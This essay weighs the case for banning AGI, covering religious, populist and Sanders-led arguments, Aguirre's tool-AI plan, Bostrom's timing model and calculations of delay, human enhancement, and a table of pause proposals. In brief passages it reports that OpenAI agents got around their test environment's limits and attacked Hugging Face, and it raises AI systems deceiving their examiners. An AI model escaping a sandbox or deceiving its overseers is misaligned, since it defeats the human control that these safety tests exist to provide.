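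The coalition also wants tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Under one principle, developers should empower their users rather than enfeeble them, and another rules out designs that cause compulsive use. By this standard, a tutoring program that makes a pupil work through an equation is better than one that gives the solution, even though the pupil may prefer the second. In law, medicine and finance, an AI would owe its client the same loyalty as a human professional. These rules are sensible ways to improve people's lives, but they are unlikely to produce the extraordinary researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want.

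### Dignity and the encyclical

Religious and populist opponents of AGI often go further than the *Declaration*'s principles. They tend to see replacing people with machines and altering people as parts of a single project, which they call transhumanism. Joe Allen, who covered the subject for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* and wrote the 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, takes this view and campaigns with the populist group Humans First. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that the AI revolution was proceeding on transhumanist lines, against the interests of the ordinary working man and for the benefit of a rich elite.

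Pope Leo XIV has given the religious argument its most authoritative form. He devoted his first encyclical, a letter setting out papal teaching for the whole Catholic Church, to AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May and the Church published it ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers, including their right to a living wage. The choice of date suggests that the present pope sees AI partly as a continuation of the old dispute between labour and the owners of machines.

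Pope Leo warns against an anti-human vision that reduces a person to data, a cog or a commodity, and says nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity, with all its grandeur and vulnerability. Senator Bernie Sanders quotes both passages in an essay summarised by inshe.tv, a Ukrainian news site. The Church's basic claim here is that "every person is unique and irreplaceable", as USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports from the launch.

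On this view, a person's worth does not depend on what they can do, so they lose none of it when a machine does their job better. This view also explains why Leo would mention vulnerability alongside grandeur. Christians have long held that people who are ill, old or dependent on others have the same dignity as anyone else, and they are suspicious of the idea that the best human being is the one with the fewest weaknesses.

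This is harder to turn into a case for a law against AGI. If machines cannot take away human dignity by outperforming people, then building such a machine does not in itself violate anyone's dignity. The violation would come from how its owners used it, for instance if they treated millions of workers as surplus. That is a good reason to regulate the owners, and possibly to ban a technology that nobody could regulate, but the case for banning AGI also needs Aguirre's arguments about power and safety. The Church has not shunned AI companies despite the pope's appeal to "disarm" AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation, and the USCCB notes that Church leaders have been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade in talks known as the Minerva Dialogues.

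### Sanders against the oligarchs

Sanders reaches similar conclusions without the theology. His essay appeared in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 and in Spanish in Desde Abajo as *No dejemos que las grandes tecnologías dicten el camino de la humanidad* (2026). It seems obvious to him that human beings should go on controlling their planet rather than give way to another dominant species, and he is alarmed that some of the richest men in the world appear to disagree.

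He quotes four of them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Altman thought we would either fade away after creating digital intelligence or merge with it, and that merging was probably our best outcome. Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", likening humanity to the small program that starts a computer's operating system. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI models might be conscious.

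Sanders argues that these men share a belief in transhumanism and are spending vast sums to put it into practice. He also cites Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, and President Javier Milei of Argentina, who has called for "non-human" corporations. AI agents would run these companies, which could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to *مستقبل البشرية لا يجب أن يُترك في أيدي مليارديرات التكنولوجيا*, Shorouk News' account of a video in which Sanders makes the same case.

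The quotations show less agreement than Sanders supposes. Musk does treat humans as a step towards something else. Altman proposes a "merge" to avoid that fate, with people changing themselves enough to survive alongside the machines. Amodei was unsure whether a model has experiences, and he could be unsure of that and still want humans to remain in charge for ever. Torres (2025) gives the rest of Thiel's exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. When the interviewer asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel replied "Yes", then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres still regards this as part of an antihumanist project and compares it with the eugenics movements of the last century. But wanting humans to change radically is different from wanting machines to replace them, and a law against one would not affect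 the other.

Yudkowsky is the plainest counterexample. He has long called himself a transhumanist, and few people have campaigned harder to stop the machines.

Sanders is more convincing when he writes about power. In *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI*, Sanders (2026) argues that Musk, Larry Ellison, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg are investing to gain more wealth and power, and he asks whether democracy can survive the influence they already have. Whatever these men believe, none of them has asked the public's permission. Sanders grants in the same article that AI and robotics could greatly improve human life. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a piece for the *Wall Street Journal*, he lists jobs and equality first among the things AI endangers and the human race last, qualified by "maybe".

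This argument is about who owns the technology and who decides what it is for. If it is right, even an AGI that worked perfectly would be a disaster for most people as long as a few billionaires controlled it. On its own, though, the argument might lead a socialist to support nationalising the AI companies rather than banning their product. Sanders supports a ban because he also thinks the product may be uncontrollable. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill he introduced in September would permanently prohibit superintelligence.

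In a Senate speech on 2 December, Bernie Sanders argued for caution in terms that involve no theory of human nature and that a transhumanist could fully accept. He said public officials would shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick, yet Congress lets companies release a product that leading experts think could kill everyone. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes his accompanying post, in which he insisted that "human beings must retain control of this planet". According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, he conceded that his critics might be right that AI will develop safely, but said he would rather take precautions.

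The populist case has supporters on both the right and the left. *'Humans First'* (2026), a Common Dreams report on Sanders rebuking Musk for worrying about AI's "feelings", shares its name with Allen's group on the right. Sanders also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), many on the left dismiss warnings like his as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the companies by exaggerating how powerful their products are. Leigh Phillips, who wrote the article, thinks the dangers are real and wants to confront them with both organised labour and state regulation.

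The coalition would prefer that nobody ever had to decide whether AI has feelings. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rules out legal personhood for AI and asks developers not to design systems that would deserve it. This is a reasonable aim, but developers can meet it only if they know which designs would deserve personhood, and nobody yet knows that. Sanders treats Amodei's admission that he doesn't know whether models are conscious as a symptom of transhumanism, but the same uncertainty also makes this principle hard to apply.

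### Whether tools can stay tools

Aguirre's plan depends on his tools delivering most of what people want from AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who endorses the essay on Keep the Future Human, is confident they can. His summary is that creating AGI is suicidal, that we are doing it for the enormous benefits, and that we can get those benefits without it.

AlphaFold is good evidence for this. Biologists had spent decades working out protein shapes in the laboratory, and a narrow program learned to predict them. Aguirre thinks developers could do something similar for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, because they can devise a score and train a system to raise it. Protein folding suited this method unusually well, since researchers already had many known structures to score the predictions against. Deciding which theory of Alzheimer's disease to pursue is a much vaguer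 task. A general-purpose assistant could help a scientist decide while leaving her in charge, but nobody knows how much slower this would be than leaving everything to an AGI. A delay of a few years would probably matter to someone with motor neurone disease, even if a healthy person may not mind it.

Aguirre's plan also requires the line to be enforceable, and autonomy looks like the hardest part to enforce. Developers put a model's generality and intelligence into it by training, at great expense. They can add much of its autonomy afterwards with what Aguirre calls scaffolding, software that feeds the model's output back to it and connects it to the web and other programs. A competent programmer can do the same to a model whose maker sold it as a tool. A rule that allows general, highly intelligent models as long as they are not autonomous therefore depends on what every user does with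 them. Strict liability might deter a large company from adding autonomy, but it won't deter an anonymous hobbyist with no money.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a related difficulty. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have little freedom to act, but the test environment imposed those limits and the agents got around them. Aguirre is right to ask instead for tools that engineers can guarantee are controllable, to a standard that rises with the tools' capability. If engineers could already offer such guarantees, there would be much less reason for a ban.

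He expects people to combine tools into larger systems that still keep humans in control, but that control can easily become a formality. A company might use a planning program that can only give advice and a purchasing program that can only carry out approved orders, with a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day. In practice the two programs would be running the business, even though each passes as a tool and the clerk has the authority to refuse.

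Caps on computation would help, since they limit how capable any of these components could become. But a fixed cap would become less effective over time. According to Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to keep up with human thought, and a later model of comparable performance, one of Meta's Llama series, needed as little as a tenth of that. If such gains continue, a cap that kept developers well below AGI in one year would let them come much closer a few years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would take useful products away from people who had come to rely on them.

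Companies also have a strong reason to push against the line. An employer saves more by replacing an accountant, which eliminates her whole salary, than by giving her a tool that saves part of her time. On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", rather than entities to replace them. That goal is almost exactly what the Pro-Human coalition asks for. The Nation (2026) contrasts it with his earlier talk of merging with machines and his prediction that "entire classes of jobs will go away". He may have changed his mind, but a company can call its product a tool without changing it, so regulators would need their own tests, such as how long a system can work without a person's approval and how many kinds of work it can do.

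A ban on AGI could probably be enforced against a few large companies for some years if governments monitored AI chips. It would be unlikely to last much longer unless engineers learn to guarantee control of AI. People who want neither AGI nor enhanced humans need a longer ban than Yudkowsky and Soares do, and they would have to maintain it with unenhanced scientists and officials.

### Whether medicine and enhancement can be separated

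Almost nobody who wants to leave human nature alone wants to abolish medicine. Supporters therefore need a second line, between healing people and improving them, which is no easier to draw than the first.

Neuralink is on Sanders's list of alarming projects because Musk wants it to create a "symbiosis" between people and AI. But some paralysed people already rely on such implants, and Sanders presumably would not want them removed. A law could hardly ban the device outright, but it could forbid surgeons to implant it in healthy people, much as regulators approve a drug for some conditions and not others.

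Regulators find it hard to keep treatment separate from enhancement. Doctors first used growth hormone to treat children whose bodies made too little of it. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for very short children who had no hormone deficiency. Their height was part of normal human variation, but a boy in the bottom one per cent for height may suffer just as much whether or not his hormone levels are normal. Once doctors could safely help boys with a deficiency, it was difficult to explain why they should refuse equally short boys without one. Something similar might happen with treatments for failing memory. If a drug restored a seventy-year-old's memory to what it was at forty, some forty-year-olds would probably want it too.

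The line can still be useful, since the law often sets a sharp limit on something that varies by degrees, as it does with the voting age. The Catholic Church's doctrinal office drew its own line in some detail in *Dignitas Personae*, a 2008 instruction. It accepted in principle gene therapy that treats disease in a patient's body. It rejected changes that the patient's children would inherit, at least while the risks were so great, and it rejected non-medical genetic engineering, which it feared would encourage a eugenic mentality. A government could write similar rules, but it would have to revise its list of diseases from time to time, and people would argue about each revision.

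It is unclear whether the arguments for banning AGI also justify laws against human enhancement. If a person's worth does not depend on her abilities, making her cleverer changes neither her worth nor anyone else's. Leo's insistence that nothing may surpass humanity could apply to enhanced people only if they were no longer human, and a woman with a better memory than her mother's would plainly still be human. Thiel's hopes for changing the whole body are much harder to reconcile with the encyclical. The word "human" is little help in judging enhancements that fall between these two cases.

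Sanders's argument from equality applies to enhancement if only the rich can buy it. Wealthy families could then add a biological advantage to their other advantages and pass it on, which would be worse than the inequality he already complains about. But this is an objection to selling enhancement on the open market. Sanders has spent decades campaigning for the government to provide healthcare to everyone, and a government that did so could offer a safe memory drug on the same terms as a vaccine. Showing that it shouldn't would take a further argument, perhaps about pressure on people who preferred to decline.

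Both traditions have a stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Everyone else would largely have to take the enhanced researchers' word that a superintelligence was safe. A populist who resents leaving humanity's future to a few men in Silicon Valley has little reason to prefer leaving it to a few genetically engineered researchers. If the researchers came from selected or edited embryos, the plan would also raise the question of what their parents and governments were making them for. Leo warns against treating a person as a cog in a machine. A child whose parents chose her genes so that she could one day solve the alignment problem might be deeply loved and glad to have been born so gifted. She would also grow up knowing that other people had chosen her life's work before she existed, and that they thought everyone's survival depended on her doing it.

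## The case for building AGI and letting it improve humans

Some people oppose a ban on AGI because they want everyone to live longer and think better. They expect AGI to be better than humans at solving hard problems, including ageing and the brain. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares want to improve humans but would ban the best means of doing so, leaving only slower ones.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has often described its purpose as solving intelligence and then using that "to solve everything else". Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* quotes his list of targets, which includes cancer, climate change, genomics and physics. He thinks many of the systems involved have become so complex that even the smartest people struggle to master one in a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about alignment but conclude that we need smarter people.

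### The medical argument

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected the same day. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He adds that China would keep developing AI regardless. He wants safety research to continue alongside development, and says the benefits of AI are "already tangible"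 while many of the worst risks remain speculative.

Castro compares the benefits of today's AI with the risks of future AI. A hospital that already uses a program to read scans could presumably keep it under the bill. The bill would prevent the benefits of systems that nobody has built yet, and those benefits are as speculative as the dangers. Someone who finds it too far-fetched that superintelligence could kill everyone should also doubt that it could cure everyone. The medical argument is much stronger if one takes both possibilities seriously and weighs them.

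### What twenty years of delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all of these deaths, a ban that delayed it for twenty years would allow 1.2 billion deaths, equal to 15% of the world's 8 billion people. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 15 percentage points.

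The twenty-year delay would save more of today's people than it lost if researchers used it to cut the risk from 30% to 5%, but fewer if they cut it from 10% to 1%. The reduction needed to break even is a little smaller when some risk remains afterwards, because AGI would have killed some of the people who died during the delay. A delay that could only get the risk down to 50% would need to cut it by 7.5 percentage points.

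On these assumptions, a 10% risk of extinction wouldn't justify a twenty-year ban, even if the ban removed the risk completely. Each year of waiting does as much harm as adding about three-quarters of a percentage point to the risk, so a shorter delay could be worthwhile for as long as safety work reduces the risk faster than that.

### How the assumptions change the answer

The assumption that AGI would prevent every death is very optimistic. If it prevented half of them, the threshold would fall to 7.5 points, and if it brought no cures, the delay would cause no deaths. Slow clinical trials matter less than one might expect, because they would delay the cures by roughly the same number of years whenever AGI came.

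Counting deaths also gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. That is reasonable if AGI would stop ageing, because both would then have had centuries ahead of them. If AGI would only cure particular diseases, the 85-year-old might gain five years, whereas extinction would take seventy from the child. Most people who would die during a delay are old, so in that case counting years of life instead of deaths would put the threshold well below 15 points.

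The threshold also differs from person to person. A ten-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance of dying before thirty, so a twenty-year delay is good for her if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Her eighty-year-old great-grandmother will almost certainly die before the delay ends, so she has little to lose if AGI is built now. Concern for each other could still lead the great-grandmother to prefer waiting or the child to prefer going ahead.

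If AGI also ended poverty and chronic pain, people who survived a delay would still lose something by it, and the threshold would rise. But AGI could make life worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper on this question, one reader argued that a near miss at alignment might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the machines. Anyone who considers such servitude worse than death has a reason to wait that a count of deaths leaves out.

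Counting future people changes the threshold most. Suppose that 100 billion more people will live if humanity survives, and that their lives count as much as ours. Extinction would then mean losing 108 billion lives, while the delay would still mean losing 1.2 billion, so the threshold drops from 15 points to about 1.1. It stays above zero partly because humanity could also destroy itself in other ways while it waits. If nuclear war and engineered plagues carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, and AGI would have removed it, the threshold would be about 3 points. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of launching AGI against such background risks. Binder was surprised how easily a gamble of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and worried that people who mainly valued their own survival should be willing to accept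 a higher risk.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many of his readers were therefore surprised when he argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), that people now alive would probably do best if someone built superintelligence fairly soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day.

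Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which would mean another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, then launching now gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on *x* would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

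These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom recognises in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. So he also calculates the best launch date. A person who waits gets the years she lives before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that she is still alive at the launch and by the chance that it goes well. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. If the risk is 95% and isn't falling, the best choice is to launch at once, because people gain nothing by waiting and a 5% chance of 1,400 years is better than 40 years. If future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, the best choice in that last case is never to launch.

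The delays are short partly because Bostrom overstates the risk of dying while waiting. For simplicity, he assumes that everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which gives the correct average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But at that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number, and 39% of everyone now alive would die within twenty years. Half the world's people are under about 31, and most of them won't face a high risk of death for decades. If the same formula uses the actual death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk from launching that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years, rather than eight months. For a 5% risk falling at that rate, launching at once would still be best.

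Bostrom also doesn't model how Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the delay. They expect very little progress on alignment until enhanced researchers get to work, and perhaps a great deal afterwards. Suppose the risk from launching AGI stays at 95% for forty years, after which the enhanced researchers either cut it to 10% or fail, in which case nobody launches. By Bostrom's figures, including his exaggerated death rate, launching now gives the average person an expected 70 more years of life. Waiting gives nearly 490 if the researchers are certain to succeed, and still beats launching now if their chance of success is above about 7%. But if the risk today is only 20%, launching now gives 1,120 years, and waiting forty years would be a bad choice for people now alive. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore support the plan if they are nearly as pessimistic about alignment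 as MIRI is.

Bostrom suggests that developers move quickly to AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause because researchers would have the actual system to study. In his main scenarios, they reduce the risk at 70% a year for about the first four months, then at 25% a year for the next year. He assumed these rates, since nobody has measured them. The pause also helps only if the system can't escape or deceive its examiners, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

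Bostrom says the paper doesn't imply any particular policy. He added on LessWrong that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse its exclusive focus on existing people, but he thought it worth working out what follows from that focus. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, finds this evasive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for a later time that may never come. He also objects that most people care about more than their own years of healthy life, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in return for living to a thousand.

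Häggström's best objection is about consent. A surgeon operates only if the patient agrees, but a company that launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would rather have kept their 40 years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a prohibition. A supporter of AGI could fairly reply that nobody asked the dying whether they consented to a ban, but that supports asking everyone rather than letting a few companies decide.

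### Whether a ban gives up the cures

Supporters of a ban often reply that narrow AI can provide much of the medical progress. If so, the ban would be responsible only for the deaths that AGI would prevent and narrow tools wouldn't. If better tools and ordinary research prevented a third of all deaths over the twenty years, the deaths attributed to the delay would fall from 15% of the world's people to 10%. Nobody knows whether a third is realistic. Predicting the shape of a protein, as AlphaFold does, is a long way from stopping ageing. Transpolitica says we don't yet know whether narrow AI and other technologies will be enough to cure cancer, and that people would find it much easier to give up AGI if they believed these would be enough.

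Another reader in the LessWrong discussion complained that Bostrom had modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but treated biotechnology, the obvious alternative, as a side issue. Bostrom does accept that longevity medicine would make it best to delay AGI for longer. In the paper he imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. It might then be best to wait fifty years for AGI, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now.

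This gives supporters of a ban a strong reason to fund research on ageing, which would reduce the main drawback of their policy even if the research made no one smarter. One of Bostrom's readers also wanted to improve human intelligence, hoping that smarter people would lengthen lives and solve alignment.

The other common reply is that a ban would only delay AGI. That is true of the bans proposed by MIRI and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which could both end, but the Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Even a twenty-year delay would be, in practice, the same as a permanent ban for the eighty-year-old.

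Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban would become permanent. The people who would decide whether to lift the ban are seldom very old or very sick, so when it is due to end, new officials may have their own reasons to extend it. Under a strict international agreement, the work could not continue anywhere else.

### Merging with the machines

Some people building AI also promise humans greater abilities, which they think we will need to live alongside their products. Sam Altman made this argument in *The Merge*, the 2017 post that Sanders quotes. He predicts that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless we destroy ourselves first. He expects humans and AI to fight if they remain separate species and both want to be dominant, so he would like them to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

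The merge he has in mind could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already started, since phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. These examples are an odd way to recommend the merge, because they show algorithms steering people, and he admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet himself.

Elon Musk gives a similar reason for building Neuralink's implants. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same might happen to us. He hopes for a symbiosis with AI, which would also spread intelligence more widely. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes the medical uses of implants as a stepping stone to this symbiosis.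 Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, explains that the connection is supposed to work by letting people communicate much faster. In April 2026, Musk still said in court that the company's main objective was AI safety, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, which relays a report by The Verge.

But a fast connection to an AI would protect a person only if the AI cared what happened to her. If engineers knew how to make it care, she would be safe without an implant. Otherwise, surgeons would be connecting her brain to something that might want to use her. Merging safely therefore requires a solution to alignment, which the merger itself doesn't provide. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses, arguing that the human half would soon have little to contribute.

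Musk's point about spreading intelligence is better because it addresses Aguirre's fear that a handful of companies will hold all the power. If everyone could think with the help of a superintelligence, its owners would have less of an advantage over everyone else. But the owners could still raise the price, and a person who did half her thinking on a company's servers would depend on that company more than any employee does now.

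Investors take the idea seriously. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up whose first funding round raised about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives milder reasons than Altman did. The company expects interfaces to give people a natural way to work with AI, and describes the start-up's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. Someone could want all of this even under a ban on AGI, because the implants could connect to weaker AI tools.

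Altman's argument against stopping is simply that it "probably cannot be stopped". *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, also predicts that society will take the risk of building AGI for now, and expresses hope that an accelerated "fusion of man and machine" will help people keep their grasp on the world. If AGI is inevitable, a merger may be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. But Altman ends his post by asking for worldwide coordination on the merger. If governments can coordinate on that, it isn't obvious why they couldn't coordinate on a ban.

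### Mind children

Some transhumanists want superintelligence mainly for reasons other than improving humans. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, says that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty. Its author hopes that flesh-and-blood humans will stay relevant but feels obliged to oppose any ban, and concludes "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide".

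The author believes the duty is to create a new kind of mind, so no programme of human enhancement could make up for a ban. The article offers little reason to accept this duty to anyone who doesn't already feel it. The author also argues, on practical grounds, that a ban would leave superintelligence to rival states and criminals, and that only a "good" superintelligence could protect us from a bad one. The author compares this to antivirus software, which people developed in response to viruses. But the first antivirus programs didn't have to work perfectly, because early computer viruses couldn't kill the people working to stop them. A good superintelligence would have to be good from the start, and developers rushing to build one would have the least time to make sure of it.

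## How a ban differs from a pause or a moratorium

Most people who want AI development to stop or slow down want something different from what Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Some want a six-month pause, some want a permanent ban, and others would let companies continue for now as long as someone prepares a way to halt development. These demands differ mainly in what would have to happen before development could resume.

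The oldest well-known call is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute followed it with the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in full in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. That July, employees and leaders of the big AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his own industry had to slow down.

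Among the campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI have published detailed proposals. Stop the AI Race, which organises marches to AI companies' offices in San Francisco, makes a single demand of the companies' chief executives. ControlAI asks lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, and its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building it for twenty years.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | What ends it | Who decides | Is human enhancement mentioned? |
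|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The time runs out | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories don't act | In a footnote, as something society has paused |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set time | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not specified | No |
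| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | No set time | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency created by treaty | No |
| Stop AI | AGI, and all general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above | Permanently | Nothing | Governments | No |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | Twenty years, in its 2024 plan | International oversight and a better science of AI | Governments | No known position |
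| Stop the AI Race | Development of frontier models | Not specified | Not specified | Chief executives, if all the others agree | No |
| Data-center bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centers | No set time | New laws on AI, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | The United States and other governments | No |
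| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress slows | Perhaps a year or two of extra time | Safety work catches up | Companies and outside evaluators, then governments | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of frontier AI | Years or decades | Enhanced researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely | Governments | Yes, as the way out |

The footnote in the 2023 letter gives examples of technologies that society has already paused because they might be catastrophic: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. If the enhanced researchers came from edited embryos, governments would have to lift the pause on human germline modification to find a way to end the pause on AI.

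### Whether a pause leads to a ban or replaces it

The 2023 signatories asked laboratories to spend the six months working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, and any system that followed these should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months may be long enough to write protocols, but it is much harder to believe that anyone could have learned in that time to make powerful AI safe to the standard of proof used in criminal trials. The signatories also wrote that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and they set no date for meeting this condition. A signatory who took it seriously would have wanted a pause longer than six months.

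In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it wasn't asking for a pause or ban on all AI research, or on products already on the market. It did not present the pause as the start of anything larger. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he refused to sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The laboratories went on training models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

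Campaigners who see a pause as a step towards permanent restrictions can point out that both need much of the same monitoring and enforcement. Inspectors who could verify a six-month halt could also verify one lasting sixty years, and companies that had stopped together could no longer claim that doing so was impossible. PauseAI's British branch takes roughly this view. It marched through London in February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, and PauseAI (2026) described that support as the first step towards binding international regulation.

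A short pause could use up the political will for a long one. During a six-month pause on training larger models, a company can still buy chips, hire researchers and test better methods on small models. When the pause ends, the company can train a larger model than it could have trained at the start, and politicians can say they have dealt with the problem.

Sanders's data-center bill would partly close this gap. It would bar companies from building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and better methods would let them get more out of the same chips. The bill would also forbid exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building abroad.

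Sanders treated the moratorium as a step toward a ban. The moratorium bill's findings cite both the 2023 letter and the 2025 *Statement*. Six months later, he and Casar introduced their superintelligence bill, which pairs a temporary pause with a permanent ban. One senator's move from a moratorium to a ban is weak evidence of what governments would do, particularly since Congress hadn't passed the first bill when he introduced the second.

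Stop the AI Race doesn't specify what should come after a pause. Before a march in March 2026, SFist (2026) reported that the group's one demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab "does the same". It also noted that the organisers hadn't explained what they wanted a pause to accomplish. By July, the condition was that every other major lab in the world *credibly* does the same. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the march because the demand's elegance impressed him, and that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI.

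The promise is easy to make, because a chief executive who makes it gives up nothing until all of the others join in. But if "does the same" means making the same promise, the last company to promise would set off all of the pauses at once. It could also mean actually pausing, in which case every chief executive could make the promise and then wait for somebody else to go first, so they would still have to agree on a date. The July wording also makes the promise safer for an American company, because one Chinese laboratory that held out would release everyone else from it.

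### Slowing down without stopping

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026, calls for the United States to support international efforts to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (Criminal Law Library Blog, *Pacing the Frontier*). The stated reason is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but the document doesn't ask anyone to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at once.

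The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the first objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the chief executives who had signed could just stop. He is right that nobody was forcing them to continue. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reply that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company that stops alone gives up its position and may hardly delay the others. This is a reason to want a binding rule, and observers can check whether the companies lobby for one.

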